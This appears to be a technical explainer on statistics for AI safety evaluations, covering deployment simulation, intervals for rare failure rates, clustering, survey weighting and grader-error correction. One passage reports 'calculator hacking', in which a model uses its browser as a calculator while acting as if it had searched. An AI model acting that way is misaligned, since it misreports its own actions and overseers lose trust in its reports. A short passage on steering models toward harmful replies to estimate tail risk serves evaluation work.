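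The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models. It left out users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, temporary chats, employee and enterprise accounts, conversations with file attachments, the coding product Codex, and the interface through which other companies use the models. A separate experiment used internal Codex traffic. Williams and colleagues note that their main estimates best represent the traffic left after these exclusions. Weighting can't extend those estimates to a business customer's users, because their conversations had no chance of being selected.

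Forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically fairly accurate, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as large. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

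Sampling error can't explain a gap of that size, because a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 in 700,000 conversations has a margin of only about 4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves real users, a problem they have since fixed. They estimate that the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two environments had matched perfectly.

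The forecasts were most useful when failure rates changed substantially. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models. Simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for tests on deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, simulation did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that it would do better.

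Even a uniform sample this large contains few conversations from rare segments. A segment with 0.1% of traffic would have about 1,300 conversations in the whole study, but only about 700 for GPT-5.4 and 200 for each earlier model. If 8% of replies in the segment were unsafe, the margin of error would be about 2.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.8 points for each earlier model. If only 0.1% were unsafe, the 700 GPT-5.4 conversations would have about a 50% chance of containing no failures. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A segment with that share of traffic would have about 70 conversations for GPT-5.4 and 20 for each earlier model.

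### A public substitute for private logs

Outside evaluators can't sample OpenAI's logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the same method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. WildChat's users agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. One failure in 100,000 conversations is a rate of 0.001%. If the true rate is about 0.003%, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

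In the main study, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. Some errors were much larger. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. For the six categories most closely related to agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks), errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories.

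WildChat is a poor basis for segment results because nobody knows how likely each kind of user was to take part. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and people may have avoided sensitive topics because they knew their chats would become public. A random sample of WildChat conversations can be used to calculate an uncertainty interval for WildChat itself, but not to determine how well the dataset represents people in crisis who use ChatGPT today.

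### Failures too rare for a uniform sample

OpenAI states that its simulation can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample conversations where failures are more likely and then correct for the resulting bias. Pinterest uses this approach.

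An unreleased model's replies don't exist when the evaluator chooses the conversations, so the score has to predict failure from the user's messages. Alternatively, the evaluator can generate many replies, score them with little compute, and send only some to the more compute-intensive grader. A score based on known failures may also miss new ones. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a score trained on earlier models' failures would have been unlikely to give high scores to the conversations that triggered it. Drawing part of the sample uniformly keeps a reasonable chance of finding new kinds of failure.

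Failures can also be rare among a model's replies to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it produced only its most likely reply. Across 10,000 randomly sampled replies per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

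To measure such small probabilities with fewer replies, Angell and colleagues applied the same weighting principle to the model's output. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to match the results of ordinary sampling. The altered model must be able to produce every reply that the original can, so they sometimes mixed the two models' probabilities. Altering the model too strongly can make the weights very uneven, much as an exponent of 4 did in Pinterest's simulation.

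The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single prompts and models that don't reason before answering. The method also estimates risk for one prompt at a time, and small changes in wording can change that risk greatly. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. An evaluator who wants a failure rate for a segment therefore still needs a probability sample of the prompts that people in that segment write.

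## Computing an interval for one segment

In the running example, the evaluator found 80 unsafe replies in 1,000 crisis conversations. The textbook formula gives an interval from 6.3% to 9.7%, and it works well with this many conversations and failures. But a proportional sample would have contained only about 30 crisis conversations. If two of those had unsafe replies, the same formula would give an interval from −2.3% to 15.6%, which includes negative failure rates that are impossible.

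### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

The textbook formula assumes that estimates follow a bell curve, but when few failures are expected, their distribution is lopsided. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed rate. A sample with fewer failures than expected therefore makes both the estimate and the standard error too small, and the interval too narrow. With no failures in 25 conversations, the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

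In any sample of more than 13 conversations, the lower limit is zero or negative when there are three or fewer failures. Cutting off the negative part makes the interval look sensible but doesn't correct the upper limit, which is often too low. For example, if the true unsafe rate is 1%, 37% of samples of 100 conversations contain no failures, and the intervals from all of those samples miss the true rate.

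*Improving interval estimation of binomial proportions* notes that the coverage of the textbook interval can be much lower than its stated level, even in very large samples. Its coverage depends on the expected number of failures as well as the number of conversations.

### The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys intervals

Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 still uses the normal approximation, but calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed one. It contains every rate *p* that satisfies

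$$|\hat{p}-p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*, whose two solutions are the limits:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The centre of the interval lies slightly closer to 50% than the observed rate does, and the limits never fall outside 0% to 100%.

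The Clopper-Pearson interval of 1934 avoids the normal approximation by using exact binomial probabilities. If the evaluator finds *x* failures, the upper limit is the rate at which a sample would contain *x* or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which a sample would contain *x* or more failures only 2.5% of the time. Software finds both limits from the beta distribution, a family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1:

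$$L = B(0.025;\; x,\; n-x+1), \qquad U = B(0.975;\; x+1,\; n-x)$$

Here *B*(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the value below which a fraction *q* of the beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* lies. The lower limit is 0% if no reply fails, and the upper limit is 100% if every reply fails.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each rate was before seeing the data. The Jeffreys prior has the same effect as adding half a failure and half a safe reply to the data. The interval is the middle 95% of the beta distribution with parameters *x* + ½ and *n* − *x* + ½. When there are no failures, analysts usually set the lower limit to zero.

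| Method | 80 failures in 1,000 | 2 failures in 30 | 0 failures in 25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Textbook | 6.3% to 9.7% | −2.3% to 15.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 6.5% to 9.8% | 1.8% to 21.3% | 0% to 13.3% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 6.4% to 9.9% | 0.8% to 22.1% | 0% to 13.7% |
| Jeffreys | 6.4% to 9.8% | 1.4% to 19.7% | 0% to 9.5% |

The choice of method hardly matters for the full crisis sample, but for 30 conversations, all three alternatives have upper limits well above the textbook interval's 15.6%. The next table gives each method's actual coverage in two situations, calculated from binomial probabilities.

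| Method | 30 conversations, true rate 8% | 100 conversations, true rate 1% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Textbook | 91% | 63% |
| Wilson | 97% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99% | 98% |
| Jeffreys | 89% | 98% |

Coverage for Jeffreys is as low as 89% partly because of where the true rate happens to fall. With no failures in 30 conversations, the upper limit is 7.97%, just below the true rate, so the interval misses it in the 8% of samples that contain no failures. If the true rate were 7.9%, coverage would be 97%. Coverage jumps like this because a sample can only contain a whole number of failures, so none of these methods has exactly 95% coverage at every rate.

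Of the three, only Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, but its intervals are wider. It suits a claim that a failure rate is below some limit, where understating the risk would be worse than reporting a wide interval. Wilson is a good default for routine reporting because its intervals are narrower and its coverage is usually close to 95%. The *meval* toolbox uses Wilson for subgroup accuracy and similar rates.

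The Jeffreys interval also has good coverage on average, and it suits an evaluator who already uses Bayesian methods. Its weakness is that when a segment has no failures, the interval depends heavily on the prior, even among priors commonly described as uninformative. For 0 failures in 25, the Jeffreys prior gives an upper limit of 9.5%, while a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, gives 13.2%.

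### No failures and the rule of three

If the true unsafe rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent conversations contain no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 2.5% gives the two-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit:

$$U = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

If a model gives no unsafe replies in 25 crisis conversations, the upper limit of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its unsafe reply rate is 13.7%. This result is weak evidence of safety. Even if 8% of replies were unsafe, 12% of samples that size would contain no unsafe replies.

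The rule of three is a quick version that sets the chance to 5% instead. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is roughly

$$U \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 25 conversations, the rule gives 12%, slightly above the exact one-sided limit of 11.3%. The rule is more accurate for larger samples. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% requires about 300 conversations without a failure, and showing 0.1% requires about 3,000. With one failure, showing that the rate is below 1% requires about 470 conversations.

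The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, with all of the 5% error on one side. The upper limit of the equivalent two-sided interval is about 3.7/*n*. An evaluator who normally reports two-sided intervals shouldn't switch to the rule of three after seeing no failures, because the coverage of the combined procedure can fall to about 94%.

In the earlier case of no failures in 1,000 general-chat conversations, the exact upper limit for that segment is 0.37%. General chat could therefore contribute as much as 0.35 percentage points to the overall unsafe rate, although the variance formula gave a margin of only 0.05 points.

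### When the normal formula is good enough

Much of the current advice on standard errors for language-model evaluations comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller treats test questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. He recommends calculating the standard error with the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a normal distribution. He also recommends printing the standard error in parentheses below the score, together with the number of questions.

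For yes-or-no outcomes, this is the textbook formula for a proportion. If a grader gives fractional scores, Miller's general formula uses the standard deviation of the scores instead. He pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 technical report used the proportion formula even for fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson formulas don't apply to fractional scores either.

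Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the normal approximation is unreliable for the small, specialized benchmarks that are becoming more common. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15, some models' intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues then measured coverage by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated the experiment five times. The normal intervals consistently covered the true rate less often than they should have. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals covered it only 92.5% of the time.

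Bootstrap intervals, which Bowyer and colleagues built from 10,000 resamples of each dataset, also had too low a coverage. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior performed well, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The Bayesian result partly reflects the simulation, which drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumed. When the true rates came from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this faded fairly quickly as the samples grew.

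The 92.5% figure probably overstates how well the normal interval performs on safety data. Most of the simulated success rates were far from 0% and 100%, but failure rates in safety evaluations are often close to zero. With 100 conversations and a true failure rate of 1%, the normal interval's coverage is 63%.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller recommends the normal formula for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works with thousands of questions, but they deliberately avoid naming a sample size at which it becomes safe. A segment of a large evaluation can be a small sample, so an evaluator might reasonably use Miller's formula for the whole benchmark and a Wilson interval for each segment.

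When failures are rare, the normal interval can be unreliable even with 1,000 conversations. At that sample size, it has about 93% coverage if the true failure rate is 1%, and about 86% if it is 0.2%. Wilson intervals take no more effort with standard software, so it is simplest to use them for every unweighted segment with independent yes-or-no outcomes.

### Several conversations from the same user

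All these formulas assume that the conversations are independent. Suppose the evaluator had instead drawn 200 users at random and graded five crisis conversations from each. A user whose writing triggers one unsafe reply may well trigger others, so five conversations from one person provide less information than one conversation from each of five people.

The intraclass correlation, written *ρ*, measures how similar outcomes are within a cluster (here, one user's conversations). It is 0 if two conversations with the same user are no more alike than two with different users, and 1 if every conversation with a given user has the same outcome. If 8% of all conversations are unsafe and *ρ* is 0.3, then given that one of a user's conversations is unsafe, the chance that another is unsafe is about 36%.

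For clusters of *b* conversations each, Kalton and colleagues give the design effect as

$$D = 1 + (b-1)\rho$$

In the example, this is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. The 1,000 conversations have an effective sample size of about 455, and the margin of error is 2.5 percentage points instead of 1.7. Putting 455 into the Wilson formula gives an interval from 5.8% to 10.9%.

Grading more conversations from the same users helps only a little. Grading ten from each user would double the number of labels but raise the effective sample size only to about 541. No number of conversations per user could raise it above 200 / 0.3, or about 667. It is usually better to use the extra labels on conversations from new users.

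Uneven clusters increase the loss. For these, Kalton and colleagues replace *b* with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the cluster sizes. Suppose 180 of the 200 users contributed two conversations each and the other 20 contributed 32 each. The average is still five, but the adjusted *b* is 21.2. The design effect rises to about 7.1, and the margin of error rises to 4.5 points.

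An evaluator can also calculate a clustered standard error directly from the outcomes, without estimating *ρ*. The formula that Miller recommends adds up the deviations from the overall rate within each cluster before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \left(\sum_{i \in c} (y_{ic}-\hat{p})\right)^2}$$

If a user's outcomes tend to differ from the average in the same direction, their deviations add up and increase the standard error. If the outcomes are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel.

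This formula needs many clusters. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with up to 100 clustered questions, intervals based on it had low coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had correct coverage at every sample size tested. When there are no failures, the clustered standard error is zero and *ρ* cannot be estimated from the data. For 0 failures in 25 conversations from five users, using a correlation of 0.3 from another segment would raise the exact upper limit from 13.7% to about 28%. If *ρ* were 1, the sample would amount to five independent observations, and the limit would be 52%.

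How much clustering affects a segment depends on how its conversations are spread across users. Suppose an evaluator draws 500 users and 20 conversations from each, with a within-user correlation of 0.3.

| Segment | Users | Conversations per user | Total | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Teenage users | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 6.7 | 149 |
| A topic that every user raises twice | 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 769 |

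Both segments contain 1,000 conversations, but the topic segment provides about five times as much information. An evaluator therefore shouldn't apply the whole sample's design effect to every segment.

Clustering doesn't always require an adjustment. If the evaluator draws conversations individually and at random from a complete log, the ordinary formula is correct for the unsafe rate in that log, even if several conversations come from one person. The formula would still understate the uncertainty of a claim about other users, because a few unusual people might account for many of the logged failures.

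### Repeated replies and translated prompts

Several replies to the same prompt also form a cluster, and Miller warns against pooling them as if they were independent. In the earlier example of 100 prompts with ten runs each, the correlation between replies to the same prompt is the variance between prompts divided by the total variance, 0.04 / 0.09, or about 0.44. The design effect is therefore 5, and the 1,000 replies provide as much information about other prompts as 200 independent ones. This gives the 4.2-point margin calculated earlier for the wider population.

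The simplest solution is to average the replies to each prompt and calculate the standard error from those averages. Running each prompt more than once still helps, up to a point. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. Two replies per prompt reduce the variance by a third compared with one, and four reduce it by half, but no number of replies can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

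Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, just to make results more consistent. In one of his true-or-false examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. In safety tests, it may hide failures altogether, since a model's most likely reply can be safe when some of its other replies are not.

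Translated copies of a prompt are also a cluster, because a question that is difficult in one language is often difficult in others. The mathematics benchmark MGSM consists of 250 problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. On results from Anthropic models, Miller found that accounting for this clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. The squared ratio of these standard errors implies that the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones, and that the correlation between versions of the same problem was about 0.28.

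The effect of clustering varied widely between benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Evaluators should therefore calculate the adjustment for each dataset instead of applying a standard figure.

A result for one language in a benchmark like MGSM needs no such adjustment, because each problem appears only once in that language. But paraphrases, templates with different names filled in, and attacks based on the same trick can form clusters within a segment. If a red team writes 20 versions of each of 15 ideas, the number of ideas may matter far more than the number of prompts.

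### An exact interval for weighted data

The Clopper-Pearson formula requires a number of failures and a sample size, but the raw counts are unsuitable when conversations in a segment have different weights. In the weighting example, the teenage segment had 12 failures in 300 conversations, or 4%, but its weighted rate was 1.15%.

Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, adapted binomial intervals to survey data. Their method, usually called the Korn-Graubard interval, calculates an effective sample size from the weighted rate and its variance, then the number of failures that would produce the same rate in a simple random sample of that size:

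$$n^* = \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat{p})}, \qquad x^* = n^*\hat{p}$$

The evaluator puts *n*\* and *x*\* into the beta formulas for the Clopper-Pearson limits, which accept fractions. The variance must account for the whole design, including weights and clusters. If there are few clusters, the evaluator also reduces *n*\*, because the variance estimate is itself uncertain. For example, the reduction is about a fifth with 12 users drawn from two separately sampled groups.

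For the teenagers, the variance of the weighted rate is about 0.00009, so *n*\* is about 126 and *x*\* is about 1.45. The interval runs from 0.1% to 4.9%, compared with −0.7% to 3.0% from the normal formula.

In limited simulations, Graubard and Korn found that their intervals had better coverage than the normal formula and two other alternatives. They applied the method to estimates of HIV prevalence and cocaine use from US health surveys. The CDC, the US public health agency, reports that the method works well for percentages close to 0% or 100% and that its intervals tend to be too wide rather than too narrow.

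*A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* describes how to use the effective sample size in the Wilson formula as well, which gives 0.3% to 4.9% for the teenagers. *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data* (Kott, Andersson and Nerman, 2001) calls such Wilson-like intervals ad hoc. *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) compares seven alternatives to the normal interval and finds that the normal interval's coverage is often much too low for small proportions in moderate samples. The normal interval is still the default in SAS (*The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*), so the evaluator has to request a different one. In R, *svyciprop* calculates intervals for survey proportions.

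The Korn-Graubard method can fail when the variance estimate is too small. This happens in the risk-sampling example when the teenagers have seven failures in 50 flagged conversations and none in 50 unflagged ones. The resulting *n*\* is about 573, which is implausible for 100 conversations, and the interval still excludes the true rate of 3.2%. Capping *n*\* at the actual sample size of 100 gives an interval from 0.1% to 6.1%, which includes the true rate.

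If a weighted segment has no failures, the formula for *n*\* divides zero by zero. A common convention is to use the actual sample size instead, but this ignores the precision lost through weighting. For no failures among the 300 teenagers, it would give an upper limit of 1.2%. Kish's effective sample size of 111 would give 3.3%, which is the safer figure to report.

Very uneven weights are still difficult to handle. *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* examined a 1999 New Zealand survey that estimated rates of 1.3% for problem gambling and 0.5% for pathological gambling. Its clusters were small and its weights varied widely, unlike those in Graubard and Korn's simulations, so the researchers were concerned that the method might not work for it. Chat logs sampled by predicted risk also have small clusters and widely varying weights. Evaluators who use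 the method on such data should test its coverage by simulating the sampling plan with plausible failure rates.

### Segments that the sampling plan did not fix

The evaluator in the running example fixed the number of crisis conversations at 1,000 but not the number involving teenagers. If teenagers account for 10% of crisis traffic, the sample would contain 100 of their conversations on average, but about 81 to 119 would be unsurprising. At an 8% unsafe rate, the margin of error would be 5.9 percentage points with 81 conversations and 4.9 with 119. The evaluator can only plan for an expected margin, but should report the margin based on the number of teenagers' conversations actually graded.

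If a segment, such as teenagers in crisis, lies entirely within one randomly sampled group, the evaluator can treat the number of its conversations in the sample as if it had been the planned sample size. The calculation is harder for a segment that spans several groups, because chance also affects how many of its conversations come from each group.

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 conversations from each of two products with equal traffic, and each sample happens to contain ten in Portuguese. A safety filter works in the first product but not in the second, so none of the ten Portuguese replies is unsafe in the first and all ten are unsafe in the second. The estimated unsafe rate for Portuguese is 50%. If the evaluator deletes the conversations in other languages and calculates the variance within each product, the standard error is zero, because the outcomes don't vary within either product.

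But another sample might have contained 7 Portuguese conversations from the first product and 13 from the second, and the estimate would have been 65%. The 990 deleted conversations per product matter because they show how rare Portuguese is, and therefore how much its count could vary.

Survey software allows for this by treating the segment's rate as a ratio of two estimated totals, the number of unsafe Portuguese replies and the number of Portuguese conversations. It assigns each sampled conversation the value

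$$z_i = \frac{w_i\,d_i\,(y_i-\hat{p}_d)}{\sum_j w_j\,d_j}$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a conversation in the segment and 0 for any other, and *p̂<sub>d</sub>* is the segment's estimated rate. Conversations outside the segment have a value of zero but stay in the dataset. The variance of the segment's rate is then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat{p}_d) = \sum_h \frac{n_h}{n_h-1}\sum_{i \in h}(z_i-\bar{z}_h)^2$$

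where *n<sub>h</sub>* is the full sample size in group *h* and *z̄<sub>h</sub>* is the average value there, including the zeros. In the Portuguese example, the standard error is 11 percentage points and the margin of error is 22, almost exactly what the textbook formula gives for 20 independent conversations with a 50% failure rate.

Deleting conversations outside the segment often makes little difference to the standard error. For the teenagers in the weighting example, the change is less than 1%. Deletion matters most when the segment's failure rate varies greatly between the sampled groups. In clustered samples, it can also cause errors by removing users who had no conversations in the segment, which makes the sample appear to contain fewer clusters than it did.

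If the logs record each product's exact share of Portuguese traffic, the evaluator can estimate the rate in each product separately and weight the results by those shares. On average, the estimate then no longer depends on how many Portuguese conversations were drawn from each product. The remaining uncertainty comes from having only ten outcomes per product, and the exact limits are still wide, at 0% to 31% for the first product and 69% to 100% for the second.

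## Allowing for grader errors that differ by segment

In the running example, a grader labeled 80 of the 1,000 crisis replies unsafe. If the grader is an AI model, some of those labels are wrong, and the Wilson interval of 6.5% to 9.8% doesn't account for that. The interval describes how the measured rate would vary if the same grader labeled other random samples.

Grading more conversations with the same model therefore gives a narrower interval around the wrong number. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a grader that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. With 1,000 graded answers, the ordinary 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy levels where the two kinds of error roughly cancelled out.

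### Correcting a measured rate

A grader's sensitivity, *r*, is the share of unsafe replies that it labels unsafe. Its false positive rate, *f*, is the share of safe replies that it labels unsafe. If the true unsafe rate is *θ*, the expected measured rate *p* is the sum of the failures caught and the false alarms:

$$p = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for disease screening:

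$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

The formula used earlier to correct a classifier's estimate of the crisis share also corrects a segment's measured rate for grader errors. The crisis segment's measured rate is 8%. If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02, the corrected rate is 0.06 / 0.88, or 6.8%. If the grader has the same sensitivity but a false positive rate of 0.06 instead, the corrected rate is only 0.02 / 0.84, or 2.4%, and about 59 of the 80 flagged replies are false alarms.

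The same grader error rates distort a segment's measured failure rate more when failures are rarer. The next table gives corrected rates for all three segments, with a sensitivity of 0.90 throughout.

| Segment | Measured rate | Corrected, *f* = 0.5% | Corrected, *f* = 1% | Corrected, *f* = 2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General chat | 1% | 0.6% | 0% | −1.1% |
| Health advice | 3% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
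| Crisis conversations | 8% | 8.4% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

The negative rate means the inputs are inconsistent. A grader that flags 2% of safe replies should flag about 2% of general chat even if nothing there is unsafe, so either its false positive rate in general chat is lower or the sample was unusual. At a false positive rate of 1%, every failure found in general chat could be a false alarm. General chat also largely determines the overall rate, so correcting that segment alone for a false positive rate of 0.5% would reduce the overall rate from 1.15% to about 0.73%.

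Dobi and colleagues analyse the same problem at Pinterest, where violations are rare. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the measured prevalence is 90% too high. Missed violations matter much less, because a sensitivity of 0.90 lowers the measured rate by at most a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes its grading prompts to minimize false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set level. Its experts usually find that the false positives are borderline material, so even an inflated rate partly reflects users' experience, but it doesn't measure violations of the written policy.

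### How grader accuracy varies by language and topic

An evaluator can't assume that one pair of error rates fits every segment. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI institutes from several countries tested two open models in ten languages. A third model graded the responses, and human annotators checked its labels. The grader and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin Chinese (10.6%).

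Japanese and Mandarin have plenty of text available, so the amount of text in a language is a poor guide to how well a grader will handle it. Some of the disagreement may also come from the human annotators. Most languages had few of them, and some annotators changed their judgments when they saw the same prompt again.

Disagreements most often involved replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The grader often labeled these replies acceptable, and such errors make a system look safer than it is. If a grader caught 60% of unsafe replies in one language and flagged 1% of safe ones, a measured unsafe rate of 8% would mean a true rate of about 11.9%.

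Graders of mental health conversations seem prone to the opposite error, false positives. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared a GPT-4o grader's ratings with those of clinicians. In the most common type of disagreement, 19.8% of 232 cases, the grader chose "High Potential for Harm" and a clinician chose "Best Practice". *MHSafeEval* (2026) had two experts label 100 counselling dialogues as harmful or not. Its grader flagged 91.5% to 95.2% of the dialogues the experts labelled harmful, but overall agreement was only 77.9% to 86.8%. Because overall agreement averages accuracy on harmful and harmless dialogues, the grader's accuracy on harmless ones must have been below 86.8%, which means a false positive rate above 13%. In ordinary crisis traffic, false positives at that rate would be enough to push the share of flagged conversations above the 8% in the running example.

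Other studies report better agreement, but usually in a form that an evaluator can't use to correct for grader errors. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of African languages, found that human reviewers agreed with more than 87% of the grader's labels across all the languages combined. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that accuracy in deciding whether a model had complied with or refused a request was typically above 85%, but notably lower and more variable for Igbo. None of these figures separates missed failures from false alarms.

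High agreement is also easy to achieve when failures are rare. If 7% of crisis replies are unsafe, a grader that labels every reply safe agrees with humans 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a GPT-4o grader's average kappa across South Asian languages was 0.63. The mental health grader in *MHSafeEval* scored only 0.33 to 0.39.

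Chance-corrected agreement can be much lower than raw agreement. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six graders the same responses in English and five other languages. On advice in regulated fields such as finance and on automated decisions about people, one grader, Command-A, gave matching safety labels across languages 98.7% of the time. Its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 out of a maximum of 1, because it gave almost every response the same label. Such low scores are hard to interpret when one label dominates, and the study measured consistency, not accuracy. But five of the six graders had higher chance-corrected agreement on safety for violence and other overt harms than for advice and decisions. The sixth gave every response about advice and decisions the same safety label, so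 it had no score there to compare.

### The margin of error after correction

The corrected rate is uncertain because the evaluator graded only a sample of conversations, and because sensitivity and the false positive rate are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. If the three estimates are independent, the approximate variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) + \hat\theta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)}{(\hat r-\hat f)^2}$$

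When failures are rare, *θ*² is tiny and (1 − *θ*)² is close to 1, so uncertainty about the false positive rate matters far more than uncertainty about sensitivity. A weak grader also widens the margin by shrinking the denominator. As sensitivity approaches the false positive rate, the grader's labels carry less information and the margin grows without limit.

Suppose humans checked 100 safe crisis replies and found that the grader had wrongly flagged six. The corrected rate is then 2.4%, with a margin of about 5.8 points even if the evaluator knows the grader's sensitivity exactly. Sampling of the 1,000 conversations accounts for only 12% of the variance in the corrected rate, so running the grader on an unlimited number of further conversations would reduce the margin only to 5.4 points.

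When the margin is wider than the estimate, a better interval is also needed. Lee and colleagues adapt one from Lang and Reiczigel. It adds one imaginary correct label and one imaginary error to each set of human-checked replies, makes a similar adjustment to the main sample, and cuts off impossible values. For the crisis segment, this interval runs from 0% to about 7.2%. The adjustment matters most when humans find no false positives, because the plain formula would then treat the false positive rate as exactly zero. By the rule of three, 100 safe replies without a false positive are still compatible with a rate of about 3%.

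In this example, the evaluator would do better to ignore the grader. Using only human labels for 100 random crisis replies would give a margin of about 3.0 points if the true rate were 2.4%. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected model grader beats the same number of human labels used alone, assuming the model can grade unlimited replies. A grader that is 90% accurate on both safe and unsafe replies is worth using only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At 95% accuracy the range is 6% to 94%, and at 99% it is 1% to 99%.

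Many safety segments have failure rates below these ranges. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on a comparison task with much more balanced outcomes, and even there none was accurate enough, though the strongest came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

### Prediction-powered inference and its tuned form

The Rogan-Gladen correction isn't the only way to combine the two kinds of label. Prediction-powered inference takes the grader's average over the whole segment and adds the average difference between the human labels and the grader's scores in a random sample:

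$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \bar g_{\text{all}} + (\bar y - \bar g_{\text{sample}})$$

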